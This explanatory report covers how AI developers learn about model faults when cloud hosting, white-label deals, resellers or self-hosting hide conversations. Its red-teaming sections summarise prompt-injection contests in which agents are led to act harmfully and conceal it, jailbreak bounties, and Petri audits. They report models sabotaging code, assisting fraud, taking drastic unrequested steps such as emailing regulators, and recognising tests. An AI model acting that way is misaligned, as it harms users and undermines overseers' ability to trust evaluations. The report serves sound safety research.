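A developer may still run the software that people use, even when a cloud provider runs the model. For example, OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, can send its requests to an OpenAI model on Amazon Bedrock instead of to OpenAI's own API. According to OpenAI's *Use Codex with Amazon Bedrock*, OpenAI handles support requests about the tool, and AWS handles those about failed model requests. A complaint that the Codex window freezes will therefore reach OpenAI, but a complaint about a bad answer may not clearly belong to either company, since a bad answer isn't a failed request.

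Claude Code works similarly. Anthropic's *Data usage* lists what the tool sent to Anthropic in May 2026, depending on where the model ran:

| Feedback from Claude Code | Anthropic's own API | Bedrock, Google Cloud, Foundry or Claude Platform on AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Usage and speed measurements | On by default | Off by default |
| Error reports | On by default | Off by default |
| Reports that users write, with the conversation attached | On by default | Off by default |
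| Ratings of a session | On by default | On by default |

Ratings are the only feedback that stays on by default everywhere, and they are the least informative kind. If a hospital's programmer uses Claude Code through Bedrock and rates a session badly, Anthropic learns only that someone had a bad session. The tool may then ask whether Anthropic can look at the conversation. If the programmer agrees, Anthropic can keep it for up to six months but can't train on it. The tool never asks this in organisations with zero data retention.

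These defaults also apply on Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic already has the text. So a developer can have every request but lack the error report that would explain why the user gave up.

When a customer connects Anthropic's desktop app to a cloud provider, conversations go only to that provider, but Anthropic still receives crash reports and product analytics by default. From the analytics, Anthropic might learn that people stopped using a feature after an update.

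A well-documented support ticket is probably more useful than any of these for finding faults in the model. Foundry attaches two reference numbers to each reply, one for Anthropic's systems and one for Microsoft's. If the insurer reports a letter with an invented deadline and includes both numbers, staff can find the request that produced it. On Bedrock, the insurer would more naturally report the problem to AWS. If someone noticed the mistake and its lawyers agreed, the insurer could also send the prompt and reply directly to Anthropic.

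The developer can also tell roughly how much customers use its models from what the cloud provider pays it. A sudden fall in sales might mean that a new version is worse, that a competitor has cut its prices, or that one large customer has finished a project.

OpenAI has accepted very little contact with users even for some of its riskier models. In August 2026 it began offering eligible Bedrock customers GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model trained for cybersecurity. According to Amazon (2026), nobody can access those customers' prompts or replies. OpenAI relies instead on screening customers before giving them access. That may well keep out most criminals, but OpenAI won't learn from it whether an approved customer is getting bad security advice.

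### When the product has another company's name on it

In a white-label deal, a company builds another developer's model into a product and sells it under its own brand. Apple's deal with Google is probably the largest. In January 2026 the two companies announced that Apple would base its next generation of models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. They said Apple's AI features would still run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, a server system Apple designed so that even its own staff can't read users' requests.

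If the product works as announced, Google gets none of the conversations. The mention of Google's cloud technology leaves some doubt about whose machines process them, but as with Claude Platform on AWS, owning the machines wouldn't by itself entitle Google to read anything. Apple can't read most of the conversations either, so it can pass on little besides its own test results, overall statistics and whatever users choose to report.

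Microsoft uses Claude quite differently in Copilot, its assistant for office work. *Data Risks* (Berry, 2026) reported that from January 2026 Microsoft would turn on Claude by default for some Copilot features. Anthropic acts as Microsoft's subcontractor, and the text goes to data centres that Anthropic uses. According to *Anthropic Models in Microsoft Online Services*, customers have to separately enable some newer models with longer retention, and Anthropic stores customers' data for these models under its own commercial terms. A billing clerk using a Microsoft-branded window could therefore be writing to Claude, with Anthropic keeping a copy.

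The brand matters even when the developer receives the text, because people complain to the company they know. If Copilot uses Claude to write a rude letter for a clerk, the clerk will blame Copilot and may not know which model wrote it, so a search for public complaints about Claude would miss this one.

Apple is building its own models from Gemini, so it may be hard to tell whether a bad reply comes from Google's original training or Apple's later changes. Outside researchers can test Siri and publish what they find, but they can't test the model without Apple's changes. Google could run the same prompts through its original model. If the fault appeared there too, Google could fix it for everyone. Otherwise, it would need Apple's help.

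### Resellers that developers haven't approved

Some companies resell access to a model without permission, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell it. They open accounts, pass on their customers' requests, and charge for each one. The developer receives the requests, as it does from an ordinary operator, but has false information about who sent them.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, so they could train their own models on the replies. Some of the access came through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated requests from its other customers.

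The usual ways of grouping requests don't work when they are mixed this way, because one account may contain hundreds of people and one person's requests may be spread across thousands of accounts. If Anthropic blocks an account, it cuts off a student who wanted help with an essay as well as the company copying the model, and the reseller can move both to another account.

The remaining feedback is mostly about the network. Anthropic reports that it used IP addresses, technical details of the requests, and in some cases information from other companies that had seen the same actors. This evidence can expose an operation that no single conversation would reveal. But Anthropic can't use it to judge whether the student's essay was any good, and the student has no official way to complain.

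Public complaints are also less reliable here. A reseller can save money by sending requests to a cheaper model while still charging for Claude. A customer who then posts that Claude has become worse may be describing a model Anthropic didn't make.

Google's addendum for advanced models requires approved resellers to impose equivalent terms on their own customers and to let Google enforce those terms directly. This extends Google's right to review conversations to companies it has no direct contract with.

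### Models that customers run themselves

A self-hosted model sends nothing back by default, but the developer can still hear about faults from a customer it has a contract with. If the insurer buys a model like Poolside's, it has someone to call, and its engineers can describe a fault or build an example with invented patients that produces the same mistake. If it instead downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights are public), the developer may not know that the insurer is using it.

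Customers who host a model themselves can also train it further or compress it to run on cheaper processors, and either change can alter its behaviour. OpenAI suspected that software differences between its simulation and its live product had made one of its forecasts inaccurate, even though it controlled both. A developer trying to reproduce a fault that occurred on a customer's machines has a much harder job, unless the customer can describe the setup precisely.

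A company that builds a product on an open model may learn more from it than the model's developer does. For example, the developer of the open-source model behind Cursor's Composer gets the reactions of Cursor's users only if Cursor shares them.

Outside research partly makes up for a developer's lack of contact with users, especially when the model is open. Blank and colleagues traced Olmo 3's sycophancy to its training data without using any conversations from Ai2's users, and they could hardly have done the same with a model available only through an API. But researchers choose which questions to study, so it may be a long time before anyone publishes a paper on a problem like a model inventing deadlines in letters about hospital bills.

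Closed government networks hide usage from the developer, as self-hosting does, but the stakes are far higher. In March 2026, during Anthropic's lawsuit against the US Department of Defense, an Anthropic executive told the court that the company couldn't see what military users typed into Claude and couldn't switch the model off. Outside researchers can't test such a system, and users who discuss it publicly may be breaking the law. The developer therefore has to rely on reports from the government or contractors, who can share only what secrecy rules allow.

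Developers can negotiate for more than this. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that its own agreement with the department allowed its models to run only in the cloud, and that OpenAI staff with security clearances would be involved. Those staff could see faults themselves, but might not be allowed to describe them to the colleagues who train the next model.

Customers may not get a fix even after the developer finds the fault. A developer can replace a model on its own API for everyone, but a self-hosted copy doesn't change until its owner installs a new one. If an open model invents deadlines and its developer fixes the problem, an insurer that never hears about the fix will keep sending patients the wrong dates.

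## What can be learned from conversations that nobody reads?

A developer whose staff can't read an insurer's conversations may still learn from statistics about them. Software could report that many patients dispute duplicate charges, or that they often ask for a shorter letter, without showing anyone a letter. Anthropic, Google and Apple have each published a method for this. The methods differ in where the software processes the text and in how they prevent a statistic from revealing one person's conversation.

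### How Clio works

Anthropic's tool is called Clio, or Anthropic Insights since 2026. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Clio*. It works in six steps:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants. Its instructions forbid names, places and other identifying details. The patient's conversation might become "The user asked for help disputing a hospital charge."
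2. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A standard algorithm then groups summaries with similar embeddings.
3. Clio drops any group that has too few conversations or too few accounts. One patient who asks about her bill 500 times therefore can't form a group.
4. A larger model reads some of the summaries in each remaining group, along with some from nearby groups for contrast. It writes a title and a two-sentence description, again without private details.
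5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. Clio sorts the groups into broader categories. Staff see the descriptions and the size of each group, but not the conversations.

The team estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost about $49. A person who spent one minute on each would need almost 1,700 hours.

To test Clio's accuracy, the team had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio matched 94% of them to the right subject, compared with 5% for guessing. Its accuracy was lower, at 84%, on a similar set about harmful subjects, perhaps partly because Claude was evasive when writing the examples. People also checked the summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations, where the summary left out some of the user's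 requests.

To check privacy, the team ran an automated auditor on 5,000 real conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The auditor was right 98% of the time on a separate test set, but it passed any text that narrowed a person's identity to a few thousand people.

These results describe ordinary use. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a deliberate attack on a local copy of Clio, not the live system, and recovered medical details from up to 65% of the invented chats it targeted.

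### Counting customers instead of people

The 2024 paper published no results from API traffic. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 was the company's first study of how businesses use its API. For its February 2026 study of agents, Anthropic required each group to include enough different tool calls and customers.

A threshold that counts customers can hide a fault that affects many people. Suppose the insurer's billing assistant sends 4,000 patients letters with invented deadlines. In Anthropic's own app, those patients would have 4,000 accounts, easily enough to pass the threshold. On the API, their letters all come from one customer, so Clio would drop a group containing only those letters. If Clio instead grouped them with letters from other insurers, the group's description would probably cover bill disputes but not deadlines.

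The rule is reasonable because a group made up of one company's traffic could expose that company's business plans. But the rule also hides faults that appear only under one operator's instructions, which a developer is already unlikely to find with its own tests.

### Can Clio find faults?

Clio can find faults that are common enough to form a group. Tamkin and colleagues used it to check Anthropic's safety classifiers and found that the classifiers often wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a résumé. The classifiers also mistook the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters for harmful content. Individual users would probably not have reported either pattern.

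The team warns that Clio isn't useful for rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore drops the minimum group sizes and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts.

Clio is also less reliable when the question is about Claude's behaviour. In 2026, Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR write their own questions and apply them to about 250,000 conversations each (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). The Oxford group's early results suggest that people tend to push back when Claude refuses or disagrees. A developer would want to know how often Claude was right to refuse or disagree, but the researchers couldn't open the conversations to check.

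The researchers also couldn't easily tell when a question had misled Claude, so they first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the actual conversations. Some questions that worked there still gave misleading results on Claude's traffic, which includes less casual and creative use. Anthropic removed the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording was at fault.

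Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives several reasons not to use these groups to estimate how common a harm is:

- If a question asks what Claude did wrong, Claude will find something wrong in every conversation, however minor.
- The descriptions tend to exaggerate. Ordinary legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice".
- Running Clio twice on the same conversations produces different groups.
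- About 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but each conversation goes into only one group.
- The accuracy figures from 2024 are for questions about topics, not about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions.

Anthropic recommends measuring how common something is with multiple-choice questions that include an option such as "nothing notable". The groups can then help explain what the conversations in each category are about. This seems sensible, but someone has to think of the category first, and a developer that doesn't suspect its model of inventing deadlines won't ask how often it does so.

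Anthropic published the groups from all three studies and gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them. The specialists identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the description echoed the project's own wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially, which will make the results safer to publish but also remove more of the unusual uses.

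### Differential privacy

Clio relies on models to follow instructions, so it is hard to say exactly how much privacy it gives. Differential privacy adds random noise to set a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect a published result.

Let $D$ be a set of conversations and $D'$ the same set with one conversation added or removed. Let $M$ be the procedure that produces the statistics, and $S$ any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every $S$,

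$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means more privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including the patient's conversation can make any result at most about 11% more likely. With $\varepsilon = 1$, it can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely. The limit holds whatever else an attacker knows about her. Some versions add a small allowance, $\delta$, to the right-hand side.

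The simplest example adds the noise on each person's device. Suppose the insurer wants to know how many patients have received a letter with a wrong deadline. Each patient's phone reports the true answer, yes or no, with probability 0.75 and the opposite answer otherwise. If the true share of yeses is $p$, the expected share of reported yeses is

$$0.75p + 0.25(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.5p$$

If 30% of the phones report yes, the estimate for $p$ is 10%.

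No single report is conclusive. Among 1,000 phones, about 100 have a true answer of yes, and 75 of those report yes. Of the other 900, about 225 falsely report yes. So the true answer is yes for only a quarter of the 300 phones that report yes. A phone is three times as likely to report yes when the true answer is yes as when it is no, which makes $\varepsilon$ the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

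This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 phones, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with 2 if every phone sent its true answer. Matching that precision would take about nine times as many phones.

Rare faults are much harder to detect. If the wrong deadline affects one patient in 10,000, then among 100,000 phones it adds about five yeses to the roughly 25,000 produced by noise. Chance typically moves that total by about 140. The insurer would need around 300 million phones for the fault to add twice the typical random variation.

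A company that already holds the conversations can do better by counting first and adding noise only to the total. At the same $\varepsilon$, the noise would typically change the count by about one, so ten cases among 100,000 would still be visible. But users then have to trust the company with their text. The company also has to limit how many statistics it computes about the same conversations, because their $\varepsilon$ values add up.

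### Apple's synthetic emails

Apple's *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes two methods, both limited to users who have agreed to share device analytics. Apple adds the noise for differential privacy on the user's device.

The first is for Genmoji, a feature that makes custom emoji from descriptions such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat". Apple queries randomly chosen devices about whether a particular fragment of a description has been used on them, and the devices send back noisy answers. Apple sets the noise high enough that it can discover a term only after hundreds of people have used it.

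Emails are too long and varied for this, so Apple uses a second method:

1. Apple creates many synthetic emails on different topics without looking at any real ones. One might ask whether the recipient wants to play tennis tomorrow.
2. It turns them into embeddings and sends these to a small number of devices.
3. Each device compares the embeddings with those of a few of its user's recent emails and picks the closest match.
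4. The device sends back a noisy vote for that match. Apple learns which synthetic emails are popular overall, but not which one any device chose.
5. Apple uses the popular emails to train or test its models. It can also write variations, for instance replacing tennis with football, and hold another vote.

The real emails never leave the device. A developer could use the same method to find which invented billing questions most resemble those patients really ask, which would help with one weakness of invented prompts.

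But devices can vote only for topics Apple has thought of. If none of the synthetic emails mentions a debt collector, a real email about one will count as a vote for the nearest alternative, perhaps an ordinary overdue bill. The votes also reflect only what people write about, not whether they liked the model's summary. Apple's method can therefore improve the prompts used for preference tuning, but it doesn't supply the judgments.

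### How much detail does the noise remove?

Google researchers built Urania (Liu, Cohen et al., 2025), a system like Clio but with a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Both systems group similar conversations, but in Urania the model that describes each group receives only a few keywords, not the conversations or their summaries. Another model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts before selecting the most common ones. It also adds noise when it forms the groups and measures their size.

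If the patient's name isn't among the keywords, the model can't put it in the description, even by mistake, so privacy doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

The researchers tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's results. Each total below is the sum of the $\varepsilon$ values for the individual steps.

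| Total ε | Groups described | Topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | – | 91% |
| 17 | about 3,700 | 72% |
| 14 | about 3,300 | 46% |
| 8 | – | 27% |
| 5 | about 300 | 8% |

The loss is severe, and the privacy guarantees are still weak. Even at an epsilon of 5, one conversation could in theory make a result up to 148 times as likely. The actual leakage may be far smaller. In a simple test with a total epsilon of 21, the researchers could hardly do better than chance at detecting whether a sensitive conversation was in the data. But they describe their test conversations as casually written, so a determined attacker might do better.

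An AI judge preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones 62% to 70% of the time, but both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when an AI rated them separately. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The non-private system put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu, Cohen and colleagues suggest that human judges might notice this loss of detail more than an AI does.

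*SHIP* (2026) and *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) both use versions of Urania as a baseline for newer methods.

Google has also applied Urania to its own users' conversations, with a far stronger privacy guarantee. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses…* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images. The total $\varepsilon$ was at most 0.04, so including one conversation could make any result at most about 4% more likely. Random sampling helps because an outsider can't know whether a particular conversation was included. The size of the sample also helps, because the noise needed to hide one conversation distorts a larger count less.

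The study found roughly 800 groups of conversations, not counting those with fewer than 50, and some were on topics as specific as designing restaurant menus with pictures and prices. It also measured a kind of implicit feedback. In conversations about social media trends, people started again with the same or nearly the same prompt about twice as often as they asked for a small change. This may mean the first image often disappointed them, although some people probably just wanted another version. The researchers didn't look at any images, so they couldn't check.

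The noise made precise comparisons between categories impossible for some measures, such as the number of words people used. The privacy guarantee applies to each conversation rather than to each person, so for someone with 50 conversations in the data, the limit rises from 0.04 to 2. At that limit, a result can be up to about seven times as likely with that person's conversations included as without them.

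### Preference tuning without collecting the conversations

A developer can use statistics to decide what to work on, but preference tuning requires comparisons. Federated learning lets the developer train on those comparisons where they are stored. The developer sends a copy of the reward model to several insurers, and each trains it on its own members' choices. The insurers send back only the changes to the model's weights. The developer averages the changes, updates the model, and sends it out for another round.

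The changes can still reveal something about the text behind them. To make the process differentially private, the developer limits how far any one participant can move the model and adds noise to the average. This is a feasible way to protect individual patients if there are a million of them, because each has little effect on the average. It is much harder to protect the secrets of ten insurers, because each contributes a tenth of the average, and enough noise to hide one would obscure much of what the model learned from the other nine.

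The limit on each participant also makes unusual preferences harder to learn. And the developer has to let insurers run its reward model on their machines, which a company that sells its models only through an API may not want to do.

A simpler option is to add noise to the choices themselves. Suppose 73% of patients prefer a polite letter to a blunt one, which corresponds to a score difference of 1 in the Bradley–Terry formula. If each patient's app reports her true choice with probability 0.75 and the opposite choice otherwise, only about 61.5% of the reports will favour the polite letter. A reward model trained on these reports would learn a difference of 0.47 and underestimate how much people care about politeness.

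The developer can correct for this because it knows how much noise the apps add, but it needs almost five times as many comparisons for the same precision. It would need about 195,000 to match the 40,476 comparisons in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3.

The noise hides which letter the patient chose, but the letters still describe her medical bill. The developer could instead ask every patient to compare the same two letters about an invented bill. The feedback would then come from people who use the product, but, much like paid annotators, they would be judging letters written for someone else.

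### Someone still has to process the text

All these methods need a computer to process the conversations, and with Clio and Urania, the company holds the text. Liu, Cohen and colleagues point out that differential privacy limits what the published summaries reveal but doesn't remove the risks of collecting conversations in one place. A hacker who broke into the company's servers could still read the originals. Apple's method and federated learning avoid this central collection, but only if the device or the operator's system can process the conversations.

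An insurer that hosts its own model could run a tool like Clio on its own machines and send the developer only the group descriptions. If one group consisted of letters that gave patients 30 days to dispute a charge, the developer couldn't tell from the description whether the deadline was real, but someone at the insurer could open a few of the letters and check the deadline against the law.

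## Where do red-teaming signals come from without user reports?

An insurer that checks its letters against the law can tell a developer about invented deadlines, but the developer can also look for them itself. It can buy or build most of what it needs for this kind of red teaming without any users.

A consumer product still provides feedback that is hard to buy. Its users find faults that nobody thought to test for, such as the macro that wiped a ChatGPT user's spreadsheet. They also complain in public, so the developer can learn of faults that nobody reported to it. A popular product attracts far more people who try to break it than any developer could hire. Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its staff and outside testers searched extensively for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Within days, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic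 was disputing a claim that someone had found one.

### Paying people to attack a model

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, tests models before release for developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company runs private contests for developers, sometimes on versions of a model without safeguards. Gray Swan vets the testers, who sign non-disclosure agreements. This secrecy is sensible when a model might reveal something dangerous, but it means outsiders can't easily judge how much the contests find or whether they are worth the money.

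Organizers of public competitions disclose much more. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues describe a three-week competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models acting as agents. In each scenario, the agent had an ordinary task, such as checking someone's email, and read text the attacker controlled. The attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and not reveal it in its final reply.

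The participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. The prizes totalled $40,000, or less than $5 per successful attack, not counting the cost of designing 41 scenarios and running the models. Successes rose in step with attempts until the end, so a longer competition would probably have found more.

Every model failed on some attempts, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures don't predict how often real attacks succeed, because participants could read the conversation before attacking and knew exactly which action to trigger, while a criminal would usually have to guess. A few skilled people also produced a disproportionate share of the results.

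Gray Swan gives its partner developers the attacks on their own models and gives government institutes in the UK and US the full data. Other developers, including small ones that didn't pay for the competition, can download the testing software and ask Gray Swan to test a model on the full set of selected attacks.

In an earlier, larger competition, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). But Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot. The best performer on the company's original site was a lawyer from Melbourne. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the $300,000 in prizes that Gray Swan offered for its October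 2026 competition.

A more basic limit of competitions is that the organisers choose the harmful actions in advance. Participants may find hundreds of new ways to make an agent leak a file, but the prizes don't cover harms the organisers didn't list, such as made-up deadlines in letters to hospitals.

### What bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty pays people to report faults to the developer. In February 2025, Anthropic challenged the public to get past a new safeguard on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, a single technique that worked on every level.

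A developer can run a bounty before it has any users. Anthropic had already invited outsiders to attack a prototype of the same safeguard, and 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it over two months. In a later bounty, Anthropic again tested safeguards it hadn't yet deployed.

OpenAI has three bounty programmes. One rewards people who find flaws in its software, as Pogorelec (2026) describes in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. In March 2026, OpenAI added a public programme for safety problems (OpenAI, 2026), and in July it turned a temporary bounty for biology jailbreaks into a permanent private one (OpenAI, 2026).

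| Programme | What it pays for | Highest published reward |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Flaws in OpenAI's software | $172,000 with bonuses |
| Safety | Mainly agents that attackers can hijack or that act harmfully, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, and ways around account restrictions | – |
| Biology | A universal jailbreak of the biology safeguards | $50,000 |

None of these is a good way to learn about ordinary bad answers. The safety programme excludes jailbreaks that only make a model rude, and it accepts reports of a hijacked agent only if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI may pay for other faults if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix. A deadline that the model invents in one letter out of 100 could harm a patient, but fixing the fault might take months of further training. Bounties therefore attract reports of rare, deliberate attacks rather than the faults that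 annoy thousands of people, which developers with a consumer product learn about from users for free.

Bounties can also keep knowledge from spreading. Testers in the biology programme sign a non-disclosure agreement, so if they find a technique that also works on a smaller company's model, that company may never hear about it.

### Governments and outside researchers

Government exercises can recruit testers a developer would be unlikely to hire. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran one in late 2024 with NIST, the US standards agency. Any US resident could join, and the 457 people who enrolled tried to get three models to break their rules. More recently, a Singapore government agency ran an exercise to test for bias across nine countries and languages. This could be very useful to a developer whose own testers all work in English,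 because a model that avoids a stereotype in English may repeat it in Thai.

Outside researchers can study problems that no customer has asked about. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report that leading models, acting as agents, sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. Other developers can test their own models for the same faults. But the work was only partly independent of the industry, because two of its five authors are at Anthropic and the lead author did the research on an Anthropic fellowship.

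### How Petri invents its own users

Developers can also have models do much of the red teaming. Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for this, in October 2025. It uses three models, called the auditor, the target and the judge:

1. A researcher describes a situation to test in ordinary language. For example, the auditor might play a patient whose bill has no date on it and who wants to know how long she has to dispute a charge.
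2. The auditor plans the scenario, writes the target's system prompt, and plays the user. If the target wants to use a tool, such as a search of the insurer's records, the auditor makes up the result.
3. The auditor responds to whatever the target does. It can also rewind the conversation and try something else.
4. The judge scores the transcript for faults such as deception and sycophancy, and the researcher reads the most worrying ones.

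In a pilot, Anthropic used 111 such descriptions to test 14 models. When the auditor gave models access to a fictional company's files and told them to act independently, some tried to report the company for plainly harmless practices, such as putting sugar in sweets. Few real companies give a model that much freedom, so a developer that relied on user complaints might not learn about this behavior until many more companies did.

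Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 descriptions. Two different auditors each ran every description, and three models judged every transcript. This produced 362 conversations and 1,086 sets of scores for each model tested, without users or hired attackers.

Petri's scores depend on how many of the scenarios give the model an opportunity to misbehave, a number Anthropic calls largely arbitrary, so they don't measure how often a fault occurs in real use. A developer could double its model's deception score by adding more scenarios that tempt it to lie. Somebody also has to think of a situation before Petri can test it, although writing a new one takes minutes, while hiring testers may take weeks.

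Anthropic has since handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, so that people will trust that its results are neutral. The UK's AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research.

### Do invented and real conversations give the same answer?

If Petri ranked models in the same order as real conversations did, a developer without users would have more reason to trust it. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers reply to 10,000 prompts from WildChat. GPT-5.4 then decided whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned, without a list of faults to look for. Eleven of the models also appeared in a published chart of Petri results, so the researchers could compare the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation:

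$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

The result was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order. If there were no ties, these figures mean that one model moved two places, the two models it passed moved one place each, and the other eight didn't move.

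One of Sheahan and Carroll's two explanations is that WildChat detects a broad tendency to behave safely, which carries over to the extreme situations in Petri. If so, tests with invented users would capture something real about how models behave.

The more cautious explanation is that common faults largely determine both rankings. Petri is meant to find serious misconduct, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown, but a model may also score badly because it makes up facts or follows instructions too readily. A model with fewer of these common faults would then do well on both tests, even if it were more likely than other models to do something disastrous once in 10 million conversations.

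The researchers don't know which explanation is right. The cautious one seems more plausible, at least for WildChat, because a fault that occurs once in 10,000 replies would appear only about once in the whole sample, too rarely to have much effect on that ranking. Newer models also tended to do better on both tests, so almost any reasonable test of quality might have produced a similar order.

The comparison also has some problems. The Petri chart didn't label every model, so the researchers worked out some of the names from release dates. An OpenAI model judged the WildChat replies, and it may have favoured other OpenAI models because they follow similar rules. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

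A developer can reasonably use Petri to check whether its model behaves roughly as well as its competitors' models. A good overall score is much weaker evidence that the model is free of rare, serious faults. Individual transcripts are more useful for finding those faults, since even one conversation in which the model deceives a patient is worth investigating.

### When a model suspects a test

Invented conversations have another weakness, which is that models often recognise them as tests and may then behave differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Besides asking GPT-5.2 to sort real conversations from tests, Williams and colleagues looked at what it wrote in its private reasoning when nobody had raised the question:

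| | Reasoning reveals awareness of a test | Reasoning considers how overseers will judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT conversations | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The model sorted conversations mostly by obvious clues, such as questions that looked like they came from an exam. It misclassified some real conversations because the users were testing the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

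Opening messages from real conversations help because they don't contain the clues a test designer leaves by accident. A real patient asking about a hospital bill might misspell the hospital's name and mention her insurance only halfway through, and nobody has planted evidence of a crime in the bill. Public logs have the same advantage, at least until the model starts using tools.

Making a whole Petri audit look real is much harder. *Petri 2.0* introduced more realistic scenarios and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced Claude models' open suspicion of a test by a median of 47%. They also hid the opportunities to misbehave among more routine material, and some models didn't notice them. A low score on the new version may therefore mean that a model behaved well or that it didn't notice the opportunity to misbehave.

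In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues had a copy of the target model criticise several drafts of each of the auditor's moves and pick the one that looked most like real use. They then showed the target model a finished audit alongside a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the audit about half the time.

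| Model tested | Chose an ordinary audit | Chose an improved audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The improved audits are still easy to recognise, but they changed which faults the researchers found. Ordinary audits had made Sonnet 4.6 look too safe, because it refused when openly asked for something harmful but often went along when the same harm was part of routine work. GPT-5.5 had looked too dangerous. Much of its misbehaviour in ordinary audits consisted of drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and the more realistic audits never created the situation that led to them.

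The more realistic audits drifted further from what the researchers had meant to test, especially with GPT-5.5. Longer audits with more attempts, using the same computing power, found worse behaviour, but in less realistic conversations. Ahlqvist and colleagues think more attempts are better for now if the aim is to find as many faults as possible, because current models rarely seem to game these tests. That advice would change if models started hiding their faults.

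*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes giving the auditor a tool that writes messages like those in WildChat. The tool made single messages more convincing but not whole audits, because the scenarios were still about harm and the conversations still developed unnaturally. Anyone testing for rare, serious misconduct faces this difficulty, since few real conversations begin in a situation where such misconduct is possible. One compromise is Lim and Neo's method of steering a real coding session towards such a situation.

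Another approach is to copy the product around the model. In an experiment Anthropic published, coding audits became more realistic when the auditor had real system prompts, tools and code. Meridian Labs and the UK institute have built Dish, an addition to Petri that runs the audit inside a coding agent's actual software. When Ahlqvist and colleagues tried this approach, Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit 21% of the time instead of 9%, but the four other models still chose it 3% of the time or less.

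The same idea could help a developer whose model runs in an insurer's billing assistant. The insurer could give the developer its system prompt and a copy of its software filled with invented patient records. The developer could then look for faults that appear only under those instructions, without the insurer sharing any real conversations. The insurer might still hesitate to reveal how its product works.

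### Protecting people who report faults

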